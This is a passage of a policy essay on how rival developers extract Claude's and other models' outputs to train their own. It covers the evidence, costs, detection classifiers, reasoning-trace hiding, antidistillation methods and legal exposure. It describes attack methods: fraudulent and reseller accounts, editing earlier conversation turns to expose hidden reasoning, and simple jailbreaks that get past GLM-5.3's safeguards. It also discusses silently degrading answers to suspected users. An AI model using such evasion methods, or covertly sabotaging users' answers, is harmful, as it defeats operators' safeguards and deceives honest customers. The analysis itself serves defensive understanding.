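Extraction probably saves a rival developer months of work and a fair amount of computing power, especially on skills for which it has few training examples of its own. The rival still needs a strong model to start from and must do most of the later training itself. Measuring the saving would require training the same model with and without the extracted data. Nobody has published such a test for any of the accused companies, and informed people disagree a good deal about what it would show.

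### The range of opinion

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, saying that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy and gives them much shorter development times and lower costs. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a company can collect a lot of cheap data that improves its model only slightly.

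The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil locks in gains for them, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If CNAS is right, a few months' help from distillation would be worth more now than it was in 2024.

Dario Amodei, whose company sells the model that the operators are copying, takes a middle position in Anthropic's July statement on open weights. He writes that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build far better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

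Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. Responding to Anthropic's February disclosure in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he says Anthropic is right to be concerned but doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies achieve after pretraining. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, predicts that even a complete cut-off would not hamper Chinese developers much. Lambert and Zyphra both distil other people's models, so they have reason to play the matter down. Fedasiuk wants Washington to sanction the operators, so he has no such reason, but he too writes that stopping extraction "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress". He credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents to its own engineers.

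Amodei's ceiling is not a strict limit, because a developer can keep training a student model after it stops imitating its teacher. A student that only imitates will usually end up somewhat worse than the teacher. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic having distilled Opus into it well. He considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that a Chinese student model will overtake the best American models this way.

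### What the experiments found

Early experiments suggested that copying was a poor strategy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the copied data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the raters had not noticed. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

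That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because the student models were small and the data contained few worked solutions. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek reported a much better result from fine-tuning several open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning traces. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the scores on AIME (a school mathematics competition), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

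| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

"Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is much smaller relative to R1 than it looks in the first two rows. The students still scored well on MATH, where most strong models score highly, but smaller students lost more on the harder tests.

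DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's traces. That model scored 47% on AIME, against 72.6% for the student trained on the traces. For a small model with a strong teacher available, copying was cheaper and better. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read its full reasoning, which an operator working through Claude's API usually can't do.

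A student model can learn a single skill from surprisingly few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 of them. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples they had gathered gave a score of 16. Most likely, Qwen had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Interconnects, Google later stopped showing Gemini's raw reasoning, probably for fear of distillation.

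Distilling broader ability takes more data, around 4 billion tokens for R1 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also tried to estimate how much less pretraining compute was needed by models trained on R1's outputs, and found several times less on GPQA but orders of magnitude less on MATH. A gain that varies so much between two tests is a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch AI looked at two broader cases. Olmo 3, the model Lambert helped to build, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models fall further behind on some benchmarks. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold. That would narrow but not close the gap between Anthropic and its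 rivals MiniMax and Zhipu, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, which they would have had to learn in pretraining, and they may do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use. Narrow skills are easier to copy. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes a 2025 paper in which researchers who may belong to a Chinese rocket-force unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarised computer code with no significant loss of accuracy. Cheung reviewed dozens of such papers and is alarmed by them, but still judges distillation's role in Chinese AI "not decisive".

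The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. The OpenThoughts 3 dataset team got better students from QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open-weight Qwen model, than from R1, which outscored it on some of the tests they cared about. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers of fully open models have struggled greatly to switch to the newest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. An operator who collects millions of answers from the most expensive Claude model may therefore find that training on them makes its student worse. It has to run experiments to find out, which use the computing power it was trying to save.

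### Sixteen million exchanges, in tokens and dollars

These results make it possible to estimate what a large campaign yields. Suppose an operator makes 16 million exchanges, roughly the total Anthropic reported in February, and that each contains 5,000 tokens, 1,000 in the request and 4,000 in the reply:

$$16{,}000{,}000\times 5{,}000 = 80\ \text{billion tokens}$$

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and all the extracted material would come to about 0.5% of that. But a developer would use most of it in fine-tuning, or just before, where datasets are far smaller, so those datasets are the right comparison. The table compares the example with the sizes that Epoch AI, Interconnects and RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* give for real datasets.

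| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, fine-tuning (2023) | 10 million |
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning (2024) | 500 million |
| R1 traces used for the Qwen students | 4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3, fine-tuning (2025) | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning (2025) | 20 billion |
| The example above | 80 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining (2024) | 14.8 trillion |

The figure of 5,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption and may be low. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks that much could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though an operator would discard much of it as repetitive or wrong. At 5,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would give only 0.75 billion tokens, and Lambert expects their effect on its next model to be negligible. In *s1*, 1,000 examples helped a great deal, but the first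 thousand examples help most when a model has never seen any, and DeepSeek already had its own reasoning model by then.

Collecting the data is cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. At the Opus price, the 16 billion input tokens in the example would cost $64,000 and the 64 billion output tokens $1.28 million, about $1.3 million in total. At the GPT price, the total would be about $670,000. Even 400 billion tokens at the Opus output price would cost $8 million. Programming agents would raise the bill because they resend long files with each request, while shared subscriptions would lower it. The operators paid the prices of earlier models, so these figures only show the order of magnitude.

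Paying people to write 16 million examples at $10 each would cost $160 million, and $10 would not buy much of an expert's time. American developers do pay for expert work, or "distill from humans", as the Zyphra developer puts it. Firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions by hiring mathematicians, doctors and lawyers to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts too, so its developers could buy the same service at home, though it would be slower and more expensive than extraction. The investor Kevin Xu expects them to do so. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he predicts that a permanent cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and mildest for large groups like ByteDance that have rich data of their own.

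### Why a small share can still matter

A rival developer mostly uses the copied data at the start of the later training, and much work follows. In Lambert's outline of how Zhipu trained GLM-5, fine-tuning comes first, then three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, tasks with tools and general behaviour. Those rounds train the model on its own attempts, which extracted text can't replace, so a stronger model's answers are of little use there. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power.

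Reinforcement learning can only reward success if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a certain kind of programming task once in 10,000 attempts. Its developer must generate 10,000 attempts, on average, to find one worth rewarding. If fine-tuning on a few thousand of a teacher model's solutions raises the rate to one in 20, the developer needs only 20. Developers call this initial fine-tuning a cold start, and it is the best reason to think a tiny amount of copied data can save a large amount of compute. Lambert expects the benefit to be greatest when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. His example is a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models have a long lead.

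The Zyphra developer accepts that the first examples help but denies that they are usually the bottleneck. The developer says the harder part is building varied tasks and marking schemes that the model cannot cheat, which a company has to do for itself. DeepSeek also showed in the R1 paper that it could manage without any examples. R1-Zero, an experimental version, went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek added some examples for the finished R1 because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway, but R1-Zero had already gained most of the ability without them.

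Sceptics tend to leave out the evidence that extraction helps. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times. The models that had undergone reinforcement learning succeeded more often on the first try, but given enough tries, the original base models solved as many problems or more. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. A model distilled from a stronger teacher, however, solved problems that its base model could not. The models were small by today's standards, and companies now use far more reinforcement learning, so the result may not hold for a model like Kimi K3. If it does, distillation gives a developer abilities that would be hard to get from more reinforcement learning alone.

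Lambert nonetheless thinks distillation is losing importance, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it did in 2024. He also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected K3, contrary to what the agencies say.

### What the gap between open and closed models can show

Many people treat the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones as a measure of copying. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score on an index of benchmarks to when a developer published the weights of an open model with the same score. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed.

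Other methods give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test whether or not they distil from another model, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies do more of this than American ones.

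These figures can't show how much any developer copied, because a developer can have a short lag without copying. The second-smallest gap in Raschka's comparison, 71 days, belongs to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 with enormous computing resources. Nobody regards it as the product of an extraction campaign against a rival, yet its gap was shorter than that of DeepSeek's R1, which was 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out this month.

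A follower can stay a steady distance behind the leaders for reasons other than extraction. It can read published research, hire people from the leaders, or learn that something is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with much less computing power. The gap between released models also depends on when companies choose to release them. A closed developer may have had a better model in private for months, and an open one may withhold its best weights.

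A sudden loss of access would be more informative, and something close to that may have happened this autumn. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies released little of note for about two months, and some observers concluded that they could not progress without a model to distil. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cites it as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. He adds that Moonshot attributes K3's leap to original design, including a new training optimiser and changes to how the model attends to long texts. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

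These are a company's statements about itself, and Moonshot might have gathered the data before the defences tightened, or got round them afterwards. Better design doesn't rule out copying, either. Still, K3.1 Pro is some evidence against the view that distillation is the core of Moonshot's progress, because the company's lag at release shrank by a month just when copying should have become harder.

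### Does copying remove the safeguards?

Critics also fear that a student model learns its teacher's dangerous skills but not its refusals. Cheung writes that distilled models "may not retain the safety guardrails" of the originals, but he cites no test of this.

Some of the accused companies' models refuse very little. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, and never got past those of the protected Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, a direct competitor of GLM's developer,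 Z.ai, but SaferAI's result is consistent with their findings.

It is much less clear that distillation is the cause of weak safeguards in student models, though it could contribute in two ways. First, the student may not learn the teacher's safeguards. An operator that wants programming data will collect solutions and discard refusals, so the student never sees its teacher decline anything. Some of a closed model's protection also comes from separate filters that block requests before the model answers, and these don't appear in the text an operator collects. Second, further training can damage safeguards the student already has, even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a dataset whose answers came from an OpenAI model. The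 share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. Other ordinary training data had a similar effect, including Dolly, which people wrote by hand, so the damage came from fine-tuning rather than from copying in particular.

A student model can also inherit its teacher's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the base models because they had also copied ChatGPT's polite answers. DeepSeek's alleged requests for politically safe replies would be another example. The traits a student inherits depend largely on which outputs its developer chooses to collect.

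The developer can also add safeguards later. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated networks in which the released model matched a closed model that Anthropic had launched in June. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill and hardware can also train out the model's refusals, whether or not the developer distilled it from Claude.

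No published study compares refusals by an accused company's model with refusals by a version trained without extracted data. Until one does, the missing safeguards are better evidence of what Z.ai chose to release than of where it got its training data. Ending extraction would not, by itself, make the next GLM model more likely to refuse.

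## What can AI companies do to stop extraction themselves?

AI companies can make extraction slower, more expensive and less useful, but they can't prevent a paying customer from saving the answers. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to collect. Their defences also burden honest customers, and an operator that faces a good defence at one company can try another.

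### Identity checks and quotas

In its February disclosure, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies therefore face more checks before they can start work. These checks, including any the law might require, show only who opened an account. A proxy reseller can open one under a real name and then pass on requests from anyone.

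Operators can evade limits on requests per account by spreading their requests across many accounts. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 26 exchanges per account per day, while a programmer working with an AI agent can produce hundreds in an afternoon. A quota low enough to hinder that campaign would make the product useless to the programmer.

Monitoring usage works better against shared subscriptions, where a whole team uses one account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for accounts with usage out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

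### How many honest customers would a detector flag?

Companies also run classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests that look like part of an extraction campaign. Other tools compare accounts to find shared payment methods, coordinated timing or near-identical prompts.

Honest customers can look suspicious too. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each common way of drawing out a model's reasoning also has benign uses. Some customers have permission to distil. CNAS notes that OpenAI and other developers offer tools that let business customers train their own versions of a model, and such a customer might well send thousands of similar prompts.

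Because extractors are rare, even a very accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to extractors. Its detector catches 90% of the extractors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 guilty accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. In general, if there are *E* extractors and *H* honest accounts, and the detector flags a share *s* of the first and *f* of the second, the guilty share of the flagged accounts is

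$$\frac{sE}{sE+fH}=\frac{90}{90+1{,}000}\approx 8\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common extractors are and on whether the company checks flagged accounts again before acting. The table adds two variations. In one, a second test confirms 90% of the flagged extractors and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged honest accounts. In the other, the company has 24,000 extractor accounts, about the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February.

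| Situation, with a million accounts | Extractors flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 extractors, one test | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 extractors, two tests | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| 24,000 extractors, one test | 21,600 | about 980 | 96% |

The assumption in the second row that the two tests make unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because an honest customer with thousands of repetitive prompts might well fail both. Still, the example suggests that a company should match its response to how sure it is. Blocking one reply because of a single flag does little harm, but closing a business's account for the same reason could do a lot.

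Whether an error rate is measured per account or per request also matters. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests at random, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mistakes are not random, so most customers would see none and a few would see many.

Once investigators find one account in a coordinated group, they can look for the rest. OpenAI closes whole networks of linked accounts, totalling thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Xinzhiyuan's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's defences. The rate rose sharply over the summer. These figures don't show how many of the closed accounts belonged to extractors, since an honest customer might share a reseller or a network address with one.

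### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning trace is the most valuable thing a company can withhold, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

Anthropic tested how much protection summarizing a model's reasoning gives by training student models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. Xu Chao reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The gap matters to a developer competing on coding, but 71.8% is still a respectable score, even if much of it came from the student's earlier training.

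OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning traces in cybersecurity. The advantage remained after the student models had also gone through light reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious operator will follow distillation with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so a defence that looks effective just after distillation may not last. In their experiments, summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini helped a student model about as much as the full traces did after reinforcement learning.

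These findings conflict less than they seem to. Javaheri and colleagues used student models with at most 3 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, while OpenAI used a much stronger teacher and only light further training. A summary may be enough to get a small model started on a school problem but not to teach a large one the details of a long hacking task. If so, hiding traces is useful because it delays a capable operator and makes it use more computing power, but it does not stop the operator from acquiring the skill.

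Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an AI agent works unsupervised. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and someone who sees it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something. A summary preserves part of that warning, but customers have to trust the company to include the important part.

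### Anthropic's October measures

Companies also have to stop operators from extracting their models' hidden reasoning. Willison's account of the research describes a flaw in the protections at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that researchers disclosed and the companies patched in August 2026. In September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had disrupted a campaign aimed at hidden reasoning.

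On 12 October, Anthropic described a set of new defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It said early evidence suggested that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

One of the changes addresses operators who had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. A developer's software receives this reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message so that Claude has the whole context. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, the API now checks that everything before the encrypted reasoning is unchanged. If it isn't, the API returns an error, or the developer can choose to continue without that reasoning.

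The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. Exempting older accounts spares established customers some work but makes those accounts more valuable to an operator. On several models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can now use it, so an operator can't easily carry its collection to a new account after a ban.

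Honest developers also edit conversations. Their software may shorten a long history to save money, insert reminders or change the tools available to Claude partway through a task. Anthropic has built replacements for these functions, but some developers must rewrite their software to use them. Those who instead remove Claude's reasoning from the conversation may pay for many more output tokens, because Claude no longer has its earlier work.

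The second change was a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Xu reports that Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of its safeguard against help with biological weapons. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack, which is much better than finding a campaign weeks later. Javaheri and colleagues had argued in September that companies needed to detect patterns across many requests as they happened, and that existing systems seemed to do so mostly in hindsight.

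Accounts that keep trying now face tighter quotas, and since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The charge alone is probably a weak deterrent. At the Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens, a million blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $4,000 if Anthropic charged only for the input. The tighter quotas should deter more. Honest customers also pay when the safeguards block their requests by mistake, though each such request would cost less than a cent at that rate.

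Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing this traffic, which totaled trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens would cost between $4 million and $20 million at the Opus 5.5 price, depending on the mix of input and output. That is a modest sum for Anthropic, but one trillion tokens is a large volume, more than ten times the 80 billion that 16 million exchanges would contain at 5,000 tokens each.

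The reported cut is impressive, but Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so an operator that evaded the classifier would not appear in the figures. The remaining tokens could also still be useful. If an operator had been collecting 80 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave 8 billion, twice what DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students on R1's traces. A 99% cut would leave 0.8 billion. The measure also excludes ordinary answers, which help a student too.

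OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Xinzhiyuan reports that OpenAI used six AI models as the attackers. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now discards hidden reasoning when someone edits the conversation before it. The test results cover only the attacks OpenAI thought to try, and operators will look for others.

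### Can a model's reasoning teach badly?

A company could show its model's reasoning in a form that is less useful for training another model, instead of hiding it. Researchers call this antidistillation. If it worked well, honest customers could read how a model reached its answer, while an operator that copied the text to train its own model would waste its money.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed an early method. As the teacher chooses each token, their method shifts the probabilities towards candidates that would harm a student trained on them. To estimate the harm, it uses a stand-in student and asks how much training on each candidate would worsen that model's performance. In simplified form, the new probability *q* of a candidate *y* is

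$$q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda h(y)}$$

where *p* is the original probability, *h* the estimated harm and λ the strength of the effect. Suppose the model has two candidates, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second would harm a student (*h* = 1, against 0 for the first). With λ = 1, the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. If both words make sense, the reader loses nothing. As λ rises, however, the model starts choosing harmful words that make less sense.

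Javaheri and colleagues tested this method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own score by 10%, 30% and 86%. They thought even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. Students trained on the altered text did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on clean text. At the strongest setting the damage lasted, but only because the teacher had become so bad that there was little to learn from it. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models.

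Readers can also see the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample in which a solution to a school problem includes the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could make a model switch languages in the middle of an English question. The paper also warns that a model's visible reasoning can deteriorate while its final answers stay correct, so testing only the answers will miss part of the harm to users. A rival method, DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer, produced text that looked plausible but was hard to follow.

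Later researchers have tried to keep reasoning traces useful to readers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a finished trace, removing much of the model's self-talk, which contains little information for a human reader. Human judges helped check that the rewritten traces kept their content. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) alters the reasoning only after the model has produced its answer, so the edit can't make the answer wrong. The edit complicates the presentation to make the underlying steps harder for a student model to learn.

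Hartman and colleagues focus on the small share of sentences in a trace that earlier research found to have an outsized influence on where the reasoning goes. Most of these sentences state a plan or a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and the calculations between them are fairly routine. If a company removed the sentence in which the model points out its first mistake about the draining tank, a reader would still get the sums and the right answer, but a student model would lose an example of when to check its work.

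Their method, TraceGuard, finds these sentences cheaply by searching for words that tend to mark a change of direction. It doesn't need a stand-in student, which is an advantage because a company can't know what model an operator will train. There is also a mathematical reason to change only a little. If a company adds random noise of variance σ² to the scores behind each of *k* token choices, the expected difference between the altered and original distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at most

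$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}$$

Changing 20 tokens instead of 1,000 makes this limit 50 times lower, so an operator should find the change harder to detect. TraceGuard works on whole sentences, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't guarantee that its changes will go unnoticed.

TraceGuard's text stayed coherent, but student models trained on it did worse than those trained on clean text. Hartman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and a company would want to know whether the damage survives the long reinforcement learning that undid the milder forms of antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues doubt the whole approach because subtle patterns in text, such as watermarks, often disappear when someone rephrases it, and an operator can have another model do the rephrasing.

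### Should companies secretly give suspects worse answers?

The American agencies want companies to go further, and in their September advisory they recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected extractors so that operators gain less from a campaign. The argument for doing this secretly is reasonable. An operator whose account is closed knows at once and switches to another account, but one that receives slightly corrupted data may train on it for weeks before finding out.

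But the agencies also write that operators have sophisticated systems to check the quality of what they collect and detect such countermeasures. An honest customer usually has no such system and no reason to suspect that its answers are worse than other people's. In the example with 100 extractors, a company that acted on one test would secretly degrade the answers of about 1,000 honest accounts to mislead 90 extractors, and the extractors would be more likely to notice than the honest customers. Some of those customers would be writing software that other people rely on.

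Anthropic had already discovered how customers feel about hidden interference after it released Claude Fable 5 in June. It passed requests that its classifiers flagged as possible distillation to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user, according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A separate safeguard, against using Fable to develop frontier AI models, kept the user on Fable but made it less effective at that task without telling them. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

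Users objected to the hidden safeguard even though few would encounter it. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a user who had been using Fable to find bugs in a large project called an open refusal jarring and rather offensive, and feared that undisclosed sabotage would come next. Within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and made the safeguard visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the hidden safeguard had targeted suspected distillation, but Anthropic's announcement listed distillation safeguards among those that users could see.

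The agencies' advice, given three months later, is poor for any account that a company merely suspects. A customer who receives an open refusal can complain, which helps the company correct its detector. Open refusals can also work. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival developer from extracting that skill. Secret alteration is easier to defend when several independent signs tie an account to an operator, but by then the company could close the account.

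### Why one company's defences are not enough

An operator can collect answers from models other than Claude. The agencies list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the sources for Moonshot's models, and describe software that automatically switches to another route when a company blocks one. If Anthropic makes Claude's reasoning ten times harder to collect, the operator may buy more from a competitor whose answers are nearly as good.

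This also weakens each company's reason to act. A company that refuses an extractor loses a paying customer and pays for the defence, while a laxer rival gains the sale. Xu reports that Anthropic makes the same point, and says it published its methods partly to persuade other developers, cloud platforms and hosting companies to adopt similar ones. Anthropic has already paid for its defences, so it would benefit if its competitors had to pay too, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

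Sharing information would help companies find campaigns that look small to any one company. Suppose the same payment card is used for five accounts at each of four companies. Five accounts might belong to a small business, but 20 accounts with the same prompts look much more like a campaign. Anthropic already shares its technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. The agencies recommend that companies also share information with API aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service.

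Antitrust law complicates cooperation between AI companies because they are competitors. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging the network addresses of fraudulent accounts is unlikely to do that. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows if the companies also exchange prices or customer lists, or agree that none of them will serve a particular firm. A start-up that lost access to Claude, GPT and Gemini on the same day could plausibly allege a boycott, especially if it was building a rival model and had never used a false account.

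AI companies can reduce their antitrust risk by sharing evidence of deception but deciding separately what to do about each account. Congress could reduce it further with an explicit exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law, included an exemption for companies exchanging information about cyber threats. But a paid request for an ordinary answer may not count as such a threat, even when the customer has lied about who it is. A new exemption would need to cover that case without protecting agreements to keep out honest competitors.

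## Is extraction already illegal?

Parts of extraction are probably illegal under American law, but no court has yet ruled on an extraction campaign. Nobody had tested the question in court when Ruwitch (2026) reported on it for NPR in July, in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*. Since then, it appears that no AI company has sued an operator and no prosecutor has charged one.

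Whether extraction is already illegal depends on the law in question and which part of the conduct it covers. Suppose a Chinese company cannot buy access to an American model, so it opens 1,000 accounts under false names. It pays its bills, collects a million answers and trains a rival model on them. When the American company closes some of the accounts, the Chinese company opens more.

| Law | What the accuser must prove | Who can bring the case |
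|---|---|---|
| Contract | a valid agreement, a breach and a resulting loss | the AI company |
| Copyright | ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of the expression it protects | mainly the copyright owner |
| Trade secrets | valuable secret information, reasonable efforts to protect it, and improper means of getting it | the AI company, or prosecutors under the Economic Espionage Act |
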